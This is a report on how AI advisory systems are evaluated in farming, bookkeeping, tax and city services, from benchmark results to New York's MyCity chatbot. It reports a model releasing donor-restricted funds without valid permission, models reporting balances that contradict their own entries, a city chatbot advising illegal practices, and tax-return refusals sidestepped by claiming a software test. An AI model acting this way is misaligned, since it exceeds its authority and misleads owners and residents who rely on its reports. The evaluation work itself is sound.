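Suppose the experts list eight facts about spraying a rice field. The model gives five, of which four match the list and one contradicts it. Recall is 4 ÷ 8 = 50%, precision is 4 ÷ 5 = 80%, and F1 is about 62%. The contradiction could be a pesticide dose ten times too high. A second model that gives the same four correct facts, plus a harmless tip the experts didn't mention, also scores about 62%. DG-EVAL needs the separate check for contradictions because F1 is the same in both cases.

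That check can also miss conflicts, because its rules don't count two methods of reaching the same goal as a contradiction. This is sensible when one answer suggests picking insects off by hand and the other suggests vacuuming them up. But if an expert recommended a herbicide that is safe for sesame and a model recommended fomesafen, the software might treat fomesafen as just another method. The model's precision score would drop somewhat, but nobody would see a warning. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that the check may miss subtle conflicts.

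They ran DG-EVAL on 1,197 questions that they had kept out of training. These are some of the results from their 2026 paper:

| Model | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 26.2% | 64.3% | 37.2% |
| GPT-4o Mini, fine-tuned on expert answers | 50.3% | 53.3% | 51.8% |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned on a larger mixed set | 58.7% | 54.9% | 56.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42.1% | 56.2% | 48.2% |
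| Llama 3 8B | 13.4% | 94.2% | 23.5% |

Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on examples of the task, nearly doubled GPT-4o Mini's recall. The best model still left out about 41% of the experts' facts. Some of those omissions won't matter, since a farmer with aphids may not need all nine facts, but others could include safety instructions such as wearing gloves.

The gain in recall came with a loss of precision. Singh and colleagues consider this acceptable because they judge omitting a dose or a precaution to be riskier than adding something slightly imprecise. That is debatable because, at 53% precision, nearly half of the model's advice has no counterpart in the expert's answer, and the score doesn't distinguish useful additions from wrong ones. The contradiction check is somewhat reassuring. On 200 pesticide questions, doses more than double the recommended amount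 appeared at most twice in any set of answers.

Four agronomists also compared answers from the original and fine-tuned GPT-4o Mini without knowing which was which, and preferred the fine-tuned model's answer in 203 of 308 cases. Only one agronomist judged each case, and they could not call it a tie.

The answer key depends heavily on Digital Green's four expert reviewers, who have five to ten years' experience and are based in Bihar, with some remote participation. When two of them reviewed the same answer, they agreed on doses more than 90% of the time, but less often on timing or on whether to use organic or chemical methods. The team's corrected answers supplied both training and test data, so part of the improvement may come from the model learning which facts these reviewers like to include.

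Performance also varies by topic. The fine-tuned GPT-4o Mini had an average F1 of 61.1% on irrigation and 56.2% on pests, but only 22.7% on when to harvest vegetables. A vegetable grower could not see this difference from a single score for "farming".

The models in the table are old by late-2026 standards, and newer ones would probably do better. But in February 2026 Digital Green was still promoting its use of small models like GPT-4o Mini, because they are cheap. Farmer.Chat costs 33 rupees (less than half a US dollar) per farmer per year, according to Rural Voice, compared with up to 3,300 rupees for in-person advice. A service on that budget can't always use the latest model, so progress at the leading AI companies may take a while to reach farmers.

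### When the right answer is a question

A farmer who writes "my leaves are turning yellow, what should I spray?" hasn't given an adviser enough information. DG-EVAL measures the content of an answer, but a good adviser would first ask which crop it is.

In a separate track of the Bengali benchmark KrishokChat, Reza and colleagues removed one to three details from each farm problem and checked whether models asked for the most informative missing one, usually the crop or the symptom. They also included requests that a farm chatbot should decline under their rules, such as a request for a chemical without a confirmed pest. On 323 test questions, the best model, GPT-OSS-120B, responded correctly 23.8% of the time, compared with 19.8% for Gemini-2.5-FL and 2.8% for LLaMA-3.1-8B.

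The team's own fine-tuned model got only 1 of the 323 right, perhaps because every question in its training examples received an answer. The results don't include the same small model before fine-tuning, so it isn't known how much caution the training removed.

The scores are low partly because the rules are strict. Models are supposed to decline questions about loans, subsidies and land disputes, so a model that gave a farmer sound information about a subsidy would fail. Models' failure to ask for missing details is harder to excuse. Qwen-2.5-7B declined 35% of the requests it should have declined, but asked for the right missing detail only about 1% of the time.

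Even when given the correct source passage, all six models named chemicals that the passage didn't support in 4–7% of their treatment answers. A service that looks up official documents can therefore find the right page and still give advice that the page doesn't support.

KrishokChat also includes 1,000 questions from real farmers, which the team gathered through interviews, Facebook groups and a farming website. On the 350 used for testing, 38% of Gemini-2.5-FL's answers contained numbers that the reference answer didn't support. The scores for general correctness are less informative because they measure how many words an answer shares with a passage from an official publication. A short, accurate paraphrase can therefore score poorly.

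One result casts doubt on the common practice in this field of having one AI model grade another. Reza and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rate answers to general farming questions, and it gave Gemini-2.5-FL's unaided answers an average safety score of 4.997 out of 5. A separate check found unsupported numbers in 37% of the same answers. The questions excluded chemicals, so the mistakes may have been fairly harmless, but a grader that gives almost every answer full marks is of little use. Digital Green's safety scores also come from an AI grader.

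### An officer between the model and the farmer

Ghana's Pezego-HITL has more safeguards than the other systems. When a farmer reports a pest, the software looks up registered pesticides in a database, drafts advice, and checks the draft against rules on doses and growth stages. A government extension officer then approves or edits the draft. The system stores approved answers and reuses them when the crop, pest and growth stage are the same.

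Li and colleagues compared versions of this system on 1,240 simulated reports, with GPT-5.5 Pro judging whether each answer followed the safety rules. GPT-5.4-nano complied 62% of the time on its own and 94% of the time in the full system. A small open model improved from 44% to 86%. The largest single improvement for GPT-5.4-nano, from 71% to 83%, came from replacing document search with a structured database of the chemicals that authorities allow on each crop. This suggests that ordinary software around a model can matter more than a somewhat better model.

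The AI judge did reasonably well when Li and colleagues checked it against 135 reports that officers had reviewed at training workshops. It caught 16 of the 19 answers that the officers had substantially changed, and wrongly flagged two others. Those counts imply an accuracy of about 96%, although the paper gives 91.9%. If the judge made mistakes at the same rates on the simulated reports, the misses and false alarms would roughly cancel out, so the 94% may be about right.

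The officers still changed 14% of the workshop answers, more than twice the rate of rule-breaking in the simulation. Most changes were to the parts of the advice where mistakes do the most damage: 16 of the 19 involved the choice of pesticide or its dose, and nine involved safety instructions. Some only added a local brand name or a more exact dilution, so not every change corrected a dangerous error.

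Officers may be less careful in ordinary work. Those in the survey supported an average of about 1,480 farmers each, and someone with that workload may start approving drafts after a quick glance. Reusing approved answers is also risky because the system could keep recommending a pesticide after the authorities withdraw it, unless someone updates the stored answers.

### One student and 420 questions about cattle

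Livestock advice has been tested even less. In May 2026 a Nigerian veterinary student posting as fatika (2026) published *Benchmarking LLMs on African Livestock Knowledge*, which reports results from 420 questions about local breeds, diseases and treatments. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model released in 2024, answered 43% fully correctly. It got 60% on tropical diseases but under 36% on traditional veterinary practice, where there is less written material to learn from. Among other mistakes, it described White Fulani, Nigeria's most common cattle breed, as beef cattle, although herders also keep them for milk.

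The student is probably right that a model can give correct textbook answers and still fail a herder. But one person marked the answers, and some of the marking is open to dispute. One question was how a Fulani herdsman would recognise trypanosomiasis, a disease spread by tsetse flies, before any clinical test. The model listed standard clinical signs, while the answer key required signs that herders use, such as a rough coat and watery eyes. The model's answer missed the point of the question but might still have helped a sick cow. The 57% of answers that weren't fully correct include partly correct ones, so that figure isn't a rate of harmful advice. The student planned to test models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google next, which would show whether the problem is specific to a small, old model.

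### Testing the service itself

KrishokChat and the livestock benchmark test only models. DG-EVAL also tests a second model that rewrites the first model's facts for farmers, but it doesn't test the finished app. DG-EVAL's questions are typed in English, whereas Rural Voice reports that Farmer.Chat's Indian users have moved from typing to speaking and sending photographs. DG-EVAL won't detect when the app mishears a crop's name or misreads a photo of a leaf. Pezego-HITL is the closest to a test of a whole service, but its main results come from simulated reports.

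A test of the live Farmer.Chat service is under way in India and Kenya. Rural 21 describes a review that checks whether the service's answers are technically accurate and whether farmers can afford to follow them, buy the products locally and find the labour. Early observations suggest that farmers trust specific, local advice more, but the official results aren't out yet. They could be more useful than another set of model scores because they would cover the product farmers have on their phones.

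### Do farmers end up better off?

Most of the evidence on outcomes comes from user surveys. 60 Decibels (2025), a company that surveys customers for social enterprises, found that 68% of Farmer.Chat users said their farming had "very much improved". It interviewed 450 Kenyan farmers in July and August 2025, according to Digital Green. These answers are encouraging, but they may overstate the benefit, because people who like an app are more likely to keep using it and a farmer can't easily tell whether a good harvest came from the advice or the rain.

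Some surveys had little chance of detecting harm. Li and colleagues asked 36 Ghanaian farmers whether Pezego's recommendations had saved their crops, and offered the answers "most", "some" and "no". Farmers could report that the advice had made things worse only in the open comments.

Randomised trials should give better evidence. *Improving smallholder agriculture with generative AI* (Abate et al., 2025) is a registered trial of Farmer.Chat in 600 villages in Nakuru County, Kenya, that ends in March 2027. Farmers in half of the villages get help installing the app, and the researchers will compare their knowledge, farming practices, yields and income with those of farmers in the other half. *Leveraging the Transformational Potential of AI to Empower Small-Scale Farmers in Ethiopia* (Abate et al., 2026) is a trial with about 2,600 farmers in 317 villages that runs until January 2028. *AI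 Advisory, Risk Communication, and Investment under Uncertainty* is a trial of an AI tool's effect on fertiliser decisions in 240 villages in northern Nigeria, and J-PAL's *LLM-Powered Digital Advisory Services for Agripreneurs and Smallholders* is a study of a WhatsApp adviser in Kenya. None of the four has published results on its registry or project page.

These trials may show whether chatbots help the average farmer, but they are poorly suited to detecting rare, severe harm. The Ethiopian trial has an 80% chance of detecting a change in farm revenue of about 21%. If the app destroyed the crops of one farmer in a hundred and did nothing for the rest, average revenue would fall by only 1%, which the trial would almost certainly miss. Neither Farmer.Chat trial lists poisonings or destroyed crops among its outcomes. Researchers could add a question about poisonings and crop losses to their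 planned surveys.

Trials of older phone services are good evidence that farmers benefit from advice by phone, but weaker evidence that they benefit from chatbots, which compose a new answer to each question and can make a new mistake each time. Devex's *Customized digital advice can help farmers adapt and thrive*, written by people who work on such phone services, cites more than 15 randomised trials in eight countries and a meta-analysis that found better yields overall. *The impact of digital agricultural extension service* (Cole, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) covers one of the largest trials, which studied a voice service for rice farmers in the Indian state of Odisha and included 13,675 of them.

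None of these evaluations or surveys documents a crop loss or poisoning caused by a specialised farm service such as Farmer.Chat. Wu's sesame died after advice from a general chatbot. The lack of documented cases is only mildly reassuring, because few of the studies looked for harm and farmers have little reason to report it.

### Compared with what?

In India, as in Bangladesh, the alternative to a flawed chatbot is often no adviser at all. Pethe reports that government advisers reach only 10% of Indian farm households and are 22 times more likely to reach large farmers than those with less than a hectare. In 2019 about 42% of households got technical advice from any source. Some of that advice came from shops that sell pesticides and fertiliser, which earn more when they recommend more. In the 60 Decibels survey, 83% of users had never had a service like Farmer.Chat before, and 87% said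 they couldn't easily find an alternative. A farmer in Digital Green's *Women Who Grow* was glad to get information without depending on "the nearest medicine shop", which probably means the local pesticide seller.

This is a strong argument against banning farm chatbots or withholding them until they are perfect, but a weaker one against testing them. It assumes that the chatbot makes fewer or less serious mistakes than the shopkeeper, and none of these evaluations tested shopkeepers on the same questions. Some farmers would otherwise do nothing, and bad advice could leave them worse off, since a weedy sesame field still produces some sesame.

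A shopkeeper who gets a dose wrong harms customers in a few villages, while a chatbot can repeat the same mistake in five countries. But Digital Green can correct a chatbot error for everyone at once, which nobody can do for thousands of shops. Researchers could compare the two inexpensively by taking the 200 pesticide questions from DG-EVAL to a few dozen dealers in Bihar, posing as customers, and counting how many answers contradict the experts.

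## How reliable is AI bookkeeping for small businesses, and who tests it?

AI models sort most transactions correctly, but they are much less reliable at bookkeeping tasks with many steps, such as closing a month's accounts or completing a tax return. Bookkeeping tests cover newer models than farming tests do, mainly because companies hope to sell AI to accountants and their clients. Most of these bookkeeping tests measure whether a model completes the task, and show much less about whether it hides a discrepancy or moves money without permission.

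### What a bookkeeper does

A bookkeeper records a firm's sales, bills and wages under the right headings, then *reconciles* the records by comparing them with bank statements and explaining any difference. At the end of the month the bookkeeper *closes the books*, which includes correcting mistakes and adding costs the firm has run up but not yet paid. Lee explains in *AI In Accounting* that the aim is for the firm's records to match outside reality, such as the money in the bank and what customers owe. The same figures later go into the tax return.

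Several companies now sell software that does parts of a business's bookkeeping. Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)* (2025) describes Digits, Zeni, Puzzle and Rillet, which invite a business to connect its bank feed and payroll and let AI sort the transactions, reconcile the accounts and write the reports. Other products are for accountants, such as Basis, which OpenAI describes as using a supervising AI agent to divide the work among more specialised ones. Owners can also ask a chatbot about their taxes.

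Automated bookkeeping has had some expensive failures. Bench, which kept books for small businesses in the United States and had gained nearly 40,000 customers, shut down suddenly in December 2024 after trying to automate the work for 13 years.

### A year in the books of one company

In a 2025 test called AccountingBench, the research group Penrose gave several leading models a year of financial data from a real software company and had them close its books month by month. It then compared their results with a human accountant's. After the first month, the strongest models' balances were typically within 1% of the accountant's. Later they differed by more than 15%, or about half a million dollars, according to Public Accountant.

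The models put some transactions in the wrong category and recorded others before correctly interpreting the source data. They had trouble undoing these mistakes. Each month's accounts start from the previous month's balances, so uncorrected errors carried forward, and the models made further errors while working from the bad figures. In a one-month test, they would have looked nearly ready for the job.

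Public Accountant reports that the models gave up on correcting the data, but not whether any of them entered false adjustments to make the accounts balance. False adjustments would be worse for an owner than a visible discrepancy, which at least shows that something needs checking.

AccountingBench covered only one company, with millions of dollars in revenue, and the models it tested are now more than a year old. Its main lesson is probably that a bookkeeping test has to run long enough for mistakes to build up.

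### Eight attempts at the same task

A larger test followed in July 2026. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models 160 tasks set in ten invented companies, each at the end of a month. The tasks included matching two sets of records, posting bills, explaining why costs differed from the budget, and working out what a company owed. The models could use accounting software, spreadsheets and email, but had to find the relevant files themselves. Forty-two accounting experts wrote the tasks and about 14 marking criteria for each.

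Claude Fable 5 did best, meeting 56.4% of the criteria on average. Muse Spark 1.1 met 52.6% and GPT-5.6 Sol met 51.5%.

Muse Spark 1.1 made a serious mistake on one of the published sample tasks. A law firm had paid $23,500 to outside lawyers on a client's case and recorded it as an ordinary expense instead of as money advanced for the client. The model checked the two records of client advances, found that both showed zero, and concluded that the balances needed no correction. They matched only because the $23,500 was missing from both. An owner who saw that the accounts agreed would have no reason to look further, and the firm might never recover the money.

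Benchek and colleagues ran every model on every task eight times. Muse Spark 1.1 had the highest *pass@8*, the share of tasks a model solves completely in at least one of eight attempts, at 21.5%. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest *pass^8*, the share solved completely in all eight attempts, at 2.6%, or about four tasks.

Even a fairly capable model can be far more likely to solve a task at least once in several tries than to solve it every time. If a model has a 50% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt, it has a 99.6% chance of succeeding at least once in eight tries and a 0.4% chance of succeeding all eight times. At 90% per attempt, its chance of succeeding all eight times is still only 43%.

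An experienced accountant can benefit from a high pass@8 by running the software several times and keeping the good answer. An owner who can't tell which answers are good has to accept whatever the software produces each month. Pass^8 is more useful to that owner because it shows which jobs the software gets right in all eight runs.

The 2.6% figure exaggerates how bad AI is at everyday bookkeeping. An answer fails if it misses even one criterion, so a trivial omission counts as much as a missing $23,500. Benchek and colleagues also chose material on which Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had scored poorly. AI does better on easier work. In April 2026 the accounting-software company DualEntry reported in *Claude Opus 4.7 Dethrones GPT-5.4 on Accounting AI Benchmark* (2026) that Claude Opus 4.7 scored 92% on classifying transactions and writing journal entries, but only 50% on closing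 the month.

Newer models do better on APEX-Accounting too. In November 2026 the top scores in Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* were 71.5% for Gemini 4 Argon, 70.7% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 70.4% for Claude Fable 5.2, which are too close to rank. The test now has 100 tasks instead of 160, which may explain part of the rise since July. These scores don't come with a newer pass^8 figure, but Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting* says that the best models still fully complete only a small share of tasks on the first try.

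A small business may not get this level of performance. In the July test, Fable 5 met 55.2% of the criteria with a budget of $50 per task, spending about $32 on average. With a budget of $1 per task, it met only 11.8%, while Muse Spark 1.1 met 47.2%. A cheap bookkeeping service might run a well-known model on too small a budget, and its customers could not easily find out.

### Why 99% accuracy isn't enough

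Suppose an AI bookkeeper makes 200 entries a month, each with a 99% chance of being right. If the errors are independent, the chance of a month without errors is 0.99^200, or about 13%. Over a year, it would make about 24 errors in 2,400 entries. The table gives the same calculation for other levels of accuracy.

| Accuracy per entry | Chance of an error-free month | Expected errors in a year |
|---|---|---|
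| 87% | almost zero | 312 |
| 97.8% | 1% | 53 |
| 99% | 13% | 24 |
| 99.9% | 82% | 2.4 |
| 99.99% | 98% | 0.24 |

The accuracy figures in the top two rows come from Digits, which reported 97.8% for its own system and 87% for the best general-purpose model it tested. In an earlier Digits test, which used 17,792 real transactions from more than 100 small businesses, none of the 19 general-purpose models reached 70%. The general models have improved a lot, but even at 97.8% accuracy, a firm with 200 entries a month would see about one error a week.

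Real errors aren't independent. If the software misreads one batch of invoices, several errors fall in the same month and other months have none. If it miscategorizes a regular supplier's invoices, the error recurs every month, but one correction may fix every instance. Many errors, such as recording a taxi fare as an office cost, are harmless.

Human bookkeepers also make mistakes, so a fair comparison would need their error rate on the same entries. The best evidence here is encouraging, but it concerns accountants who use AI, not AI alone. Public Accountant describes a Stanford–MIT study in which accountants with AI tools closed the monthly books 7.5 days sooner, with no loss of quality. These accountants could spot and fix a strange entry, but an owner who buys the software instead of hiring an accountant may not be able to.

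### Can a model do a tax return?

Tax is easier to test than month-end work because most returns have one right answer. *TaxCalcBench* (Bock, Molisee and colleagues, 2025) gave models all the facts needed for 51 fairly simple American personal tax returns and checked the main lines of the completed form. In July 2025 the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got 32% of the returns completely right, and Claude Opus 4 got 27%.

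Some of the failures were tiny. Claude Opus 4 calculated the tax on $26,000 from the percentage rates and got $2,789, but the official instructions require a lookup table, which gives $2,792. The $3 difference made the whole return wrong. When each line was allowed to be off by up to $5, Gemini's score rose to 52%. Other mistakes caused more errors further down the form, as in one return where Gemini 2.5 Flash used the wrong poverty threshold to calculate a health-insurance credit.

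The models also sometimes refused to prepare what looked like a real tax return. Bock and colleagues avoided these refusals by telling the models they were helping to test tax software.

Newer models score roughly twice as high on an updated version of the test. Han, Takashima and colleagues reported in *Law And Order* (October 2026) that GPT-6 got 66% of returns completely right when it could search the web. Claude Opus 5.5 got 64% and Claude Fable 5.1 got 48%. Without web search, GPT-6 got 38%.

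The same team got much better results by having the model write a tax program instead of filling in the returns. GPT-6 turned the official forms and instructions into code, with one function for each box. The team ran the code on example returns, and GPT-6 rewrote the function for any box that came out wrong. The finished program got every test return right. The paper reports 51 returns, but its percentages fit 50 returns for the unaided models and 40 for the programs, so the comparison may not be exact. Weaker models wrote less accurate programs. Claude Fable 5.1's program got 72.5% of returns right after the same kind of repair.

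This resembles the result in Ghana, where a database of approved pesticides improved the farm adviser more than any other single change. A tax program gives the same answer each time, and an accountant can inspect the rule behind a wrong figure. An owner would therefore be safer with a chatbot that passes the numbers to a tested tax program than with one that does the calculation itself.

Real taxpayers also leave things out. DAPLab's *TaxLab*, a Columbia University benchmark from November 2026, withholds some facts in each of its 55 invented cases, and a simulated taxpayer reveals them only when the model asks. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with every checked field right in 64.0% of cases. Claude Fable 5.1 reached the correct final outcome more often, in 81.8% of cases. Models seem to handle missing information much better here than in the Bengali farming test, though that test used weaker models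 and tested a different skill.

Both tests concern personal income tax. They are relevant to sole traders, who in the United States report their business profits on a personal return, but a café with five employees also has to file payroll and sales taxes.

Question-and-answer tests are broader but harder to interpret. Vals AI retired its *TaxEval* test in September 2026 because scores had stopped rising, which doesn't mean that models can now give reliable tax advice. The best score at that point was 80.38%, by Muse Spark 1.2. GPT-5.5 scored 75.0%, barely above the 74.5% scored by GPT-4o from November 2024. Models probably learned more about tax in that time than this difference suggests, so some answers may have been marked wrong because of faults in the answer key or the AI grader.

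A small, informal test by the personal-finance site The Finance Buff shows how much a chatbot's tax answer can depend on whether the user knows which deductions to ask about. In 2026 its author gave four chatbots the same tax case, then prompted them to look again at a new deduction for cash donations. All four changed their answers. ChatGPT 5.4 Thinking Mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 then matched the author's calculator at $1,640, while Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.20 both gave $1,411.

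### Which of these mistakes are safety failures?

A safety test for bookkeeping should concentrate on mistakes that can seriously hurt a business, rather than minor ones like misfiling a taxi fare. The serious mistakes are hiding a discrepancy, inventing an entry, making a payment without permission, and giving tax advice that leads to a penalty.

The FinBalance benchmark comes close to measuring hidden discrepancies. It compares the balance sheet a model reports with the one that follows from the model's own entries. PulseAugur's *New benchmark reveals LLMs struggle with multi-document accounting reconciliation* describes significant gaps between the two. These gaps would mislead a business owner, though they don't show that the model was trying to deceive anyone. APEX-Accounting also contains deliberate contradictions for models to find. In seven of the 74 failures that Benchek and colleagues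 classified, a model worked out a correct result but later dropped or contradicted it.

APEX-Accounting could miss invented entries because its AI grader receives the model's final message but not the steps that led to it. If a model posted a false entry in the accounting software and left it out of its final message, the grader couldn't penalize it. A simple remedy would be to compare the ledger before and after the task and flag any change the task didn't call for.

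**Unauthorised payments.** The tools in APEX-Accounting can't make payments. The nearest thing to an unauthorised payment was Claude Fable 5's decision to release $15,000 that a donor had restricted to a particular purpose. It treated a programme director's report as the donor's written permission. General safety tests that hide malicious instructions in documents given to AI agents may be more relevant, since a fake invoice could contain such instructions.

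Wrong tax advice has the best test coverage, but the tests count errors without measuring the damage they do. A return that is off by $3 counts the same as one that leaves out half the owner's income.

Having a second AI check the first one's work might not help much. In *FINVERBENCH*, Panda (2026) inserted errors into some sets of company accounts and asked models whether each set was consistent. In nine of 14 complete runs, the model reported errors in 95–100% of the error-free accounts. One run raised no false alarms and still caught 79% of the errors when the figures were rounded as they would be in practice, so the task is possible. However, these accounts came from very large American companies, and a small shop's unsorted receipts would pose different problems.

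APEX-Accounting also doesn't test whether a model knows when to stop and ask, a skill that owners need from a bookkeeper. Benchek and colleagues excluded tasks that required human input, though they acknowledge that real accountants must constantly decide whether to ask a question or make an assumption. TaxLab shows that researchers can test this skill with a simulated client.

### Tests by companies with something to sell

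Most of these tests come from businesses with a stake in the result. Mercor built APEX-Accounting with Ramp, which sells an AI product for accountants called Stack. Mercor licenses more than 50,000 expert-written tasks for training AI. Benchek and colleagues, most of whom work at Mercor, conclude that progress will come mainly from better models, including through accounting-specific training. That may well be right, but it is also a reason to license Mercor's training tasks.

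Ramp, the test's sponsor, benefits if general-purpose models look inadequate without specialised software, but a setup modelled on Ramp's own raised scores by only 1.2 percentage points on average. Kern, Bennett and colleagues (2026) stress in *Introducing the AI Productivity Index for Accounting* that this was not a test of Ramp's product, Stack, which has other controls and features. The most detailed bookkeeping test available therefore doesn't show how well Stack works.

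Bock and colleagues concluded that AI still needs tax-calculation software, but they work for Column Tax, which makes such software. Their commercial interest is a reason to look for independent confirmation, and later work by Han and colleagues, most of whom are at universities, supports the same conclusion.

DualEntry is more open than most about its commercial interest. Its finance chief, Woosung Chun, wrote that the company tested 19 models on 101 accounting tasks because it builds AI accounting software and needed to know where AI falls short. DualEntry's *Elon Musk's Grok Beat ChatGPT & Claude at Accounting (2026)* (2026) reports that the winning Grok model in a later round got about one task in six wrong. These results are a useful rough guide, but the company chose the tasks and sells a product that is supposed to do them better.

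Vendors' warnings about losses caused by AI deserve less trust than their tests. According to the headline of Omni Calculator's *Be Careful* (2026), up to 78% of answers to tax calculations are incorrect, but in the text the 78% measures how "unstable" answers were across finance and economics. The company also warns of a possible wave of tax audits, but this is a prediction from a business that makes online calculators. A count of real penalties that followed from AI advice would be much better evidence.

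Even so, commercial demand has given bookkeeping a regular supply of difficult tests run on the newest models, which farming mostly lacks. Accountants pay for software and have professional reasons to ask whether it works before they rely on it. A corner shop benefits indirectly if its software uses one of the tested models.

The benefit shrinks outside the United States. All ten companies in APEX-Accounting follow American accounting rules, and TaxCalcBench and TaxLab use American tax law. Some tests cover other countries. *TaxPraBen* (2026) covers Chinese tax practice, and *Large Language Models Acing Chartered Accountancy* (Gupta, Singhania and colleagues, 2025) uses questions from India's accountancy exams. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 56% overall on the Indian questions but got only 20% on one of the taxation papers. Current models would almost certainly do better, but tests based on American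 tax law can't measure how much better.

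## How are AI systems in municipal services tested, and what do the tests find?

AI models get more questions wrong about local government than about national government, and they almost never respond "I don't know." New York City's MyCity chatbot, for example, advised business owners to do things that were illegal, and it stayed online for nearly two years after reporters exposed the bad advice. The tests mostly cover question answering, although cities also use AI for other work, such as choosing which child-protection cases to review.

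### From permits to child protection

Cities can use AI to draft emails, take minutes or help handle emergency calls, as well as to run chatbots that explain permits and benefits. In New York, an app for non-emergency requests matches a resident's photo to the right type of complaint, and environmental officials use AI to check videos of idling vehicles, according to City & State's *Mamdani’s government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026).

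New York law requires city agencies to report their algorithmic tools each year. The New York City Office of Technology and Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026) lists 86 tools at 19 agencies in 2025, up from 55 a year earlier. Another 39 agencies, including the buildings department, reported none. The total is a poor measure of exposure because it combines chatbots with older statistical models and counts a tool that runs once a year the same as one in daily use.

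Chatbots at national agencies can have far more users than municipal ones. Those at the US tax, social security and disease-control agencies have handled over 70 million interactions, according to figures cited in *CIVI* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026). The MyCity chatbot received about 2,200 questions in July and August 2025, or roughly 35 a day.

### Advice to break the law

New York City launched the chatbot in autumn 2023 as a pilot for small businesses. In *Mayor Adams Releases First-of-Its-Kind Plan For Responsible Artificial Intelligence Use* (2023), the Mayor's Office promised that the chatbot would provide trusted information from more than 2,000 official web pages, including advice on avoiding fines.

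In March 2024, reporters from The Markup and THE CITY asked New York City's chatbot questions that a shop owner or landlord might ask. It answered that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips, that shops could refuse cash, and that landlords could turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers. The first two are illegal in New York, and the third is illegal except in rare circumstances. The chatbot also failed to give the correct minimum wage.

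New York City's chatbot also gave inconsistent answers. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024) reports that it told a lawyer that tenants can't withhold rent if the landlord won't make repairs. When the reporters repeated the lawyer's question twice in the same words, they got two very different replies, though the city may have been changing the chatbot at the time. A tester who asks each question only once can easily miss this inconsistency.

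Mayor Eric Adams kept the chatbot online and said his team would fix it. The city added a warning not to use the answers as legal or professional advice, but the chatbot answered yes when the reporters asked whether they could use it for professional business advice.

City officials had already thought about this danger. At a panel discussion that March, the small-business commissioner, Kevin Kim, mentioned that Air Canada's chatbot had misinformed a customer about refunds and the airline was sued over it. He said this couldn't happen to government. Officials could have tested for this type of failure with questions from the city's own lawyers.

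### The same 50 complaints

The city later corrected some answers and seemed to narrow the range of questions the chatbot would answer, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). In March 2025 the city expanded the chatbot to cover general city services. City auditors then examined the chatbot for the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025).

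The auditors found that the chatbot often failed to answer reasonable questions. It gave no information about where a restaurant could put its trash, but gave a detailed answer when the auditors asked again. It gave a useful reply about a summer programme for a "5 year old kid", but not for a "kid 5 year old". Writing "nyc" instead of "NYC" could also change the result. The auditors point out that this sensitivity to wording may particularly affect people who have learning disabilities or speak English as a second language. The city's own staff had identified 48 questions that the chatbot should have answered, and it had failed to answer 23 of them.

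The auditors reported that 71% of user feedback was negative, while the city put the figure at about 2.25%. Both were probably counting the same complaints. In July and August 2025, 70 people rated an answer, and 50 of them gave it a thumbs down. That is 71% of the ratings but only 2.3% of the 2,200 questions asked. Neither percentage measures how many answers were wrong. The city's method counts everyone who didn't leave a rating as satisfied. The auditors' figure covers only about 3% of questions, and annoyed users may be more likely to leave a rating.

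The city also claimed that 95–99% of answers were accurate. The auditors found that the city had divided by the number of prompts recorded instead of the larger number of questions asked. Correcting this lowered the range to 84.8–92.7% for August 2025. At about 1,100 questions a month, roughly 80 to 170 would not get an accurate answer.

The corrected range still depends on the city's marking, which the auditors had reason to doubt because the city's August report recorded no inconsistent answers, while the auditors found some just by repeating questions. The auditors' tests were too limited to produce an error rate, and they acknowledge that the results can't be generalised to all the chatbot's answers.

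### What the city tested before launch

There is little public record of testing before launch. The city gave the auditors a one-page summary of a 2023 test, which wasn't detailed enough to show whether anyone had checked for wrong or inconsistent answers. A member of the city's small-business commission also helped with usability testing of the new business website. Usability testing can show whether people find a site easy to use, but not whether its advice is legal.

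In a reply included in the full audit document from the New York City Comptroller (2025), city officials said they already did *red-teaming* (deliberately trying to make a system fail) and reviewed the chatbot's answers every week. If so, these checks either missed some serious mistakes or didn't lead to effective fixes.

The city's policy required simple pages to respond in under three seconds on average before release, but the audit doesn't mention a comparable pass mark for correct answers.

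Adams's successor, Zohran Mamdani, called the MyCity chatbot "functionally unusable" in January 2026 and listed it among possible budget savings. It was offline by 4 February. A member of his transition team had seen the reporters' findings, so their testing eventually had an effect. The chatbot received about 35 questions a day. Relative to that usage, it may be one of the most closely examined chatbots anywhere, but most of the scrutiny came after people had started relying on it.

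A 2025 city law requires a new office to assess the risks of agencies' algorithmic tools. The office was due to open by June 2026, but City & State found no sign of it in July.

### Local rules are harder

Many residents will never use a city's own chatbot because they already have ChatGPT or Gemini on their phones. CIVI, a benchmark Liu and colleagues published in September 2026, tests how well general-purpose models answer questions about government when they can search the web.

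One test has 4,097 questions drawn from 576 official web pages in the United States, Canada and Australia. The questions cover public safety, economic affairs, health and social support, with roughly equal numbers about federal, state or provincial, and local government. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the questions, and two researchers checked each one against its source page.

Each question has eight options, and the model must choose all the correct ones and no others. One question asks how to get a criminal-record check in Australia. Applying through an accredited organisation and applying through a police agency are both correct, and a model that chooses only one of them gets no credit. With 255 possible combinations, a random guess will almost always fail.

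Ten models could search up to three times per question and retrieve up to ten pages. The table shows their overall accuracy and how often they searched.

| Model | Accuracy | Searched on federal questions | Searched on local questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.3% | 41.1% | 85.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.9% | 40.4% | 93.3% |
| GPT-5.2 Chat | 68.5% | 19.1% | 81.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1% | at least 99% | at least 99% |
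| Gemini 3 Flash | 62.4% | 5.0% | 28.4% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 60.2% | 9.0% | 42.9% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 57.2% | 41.7% | 91.6% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 55.3% | 57.2% | 90.0% |
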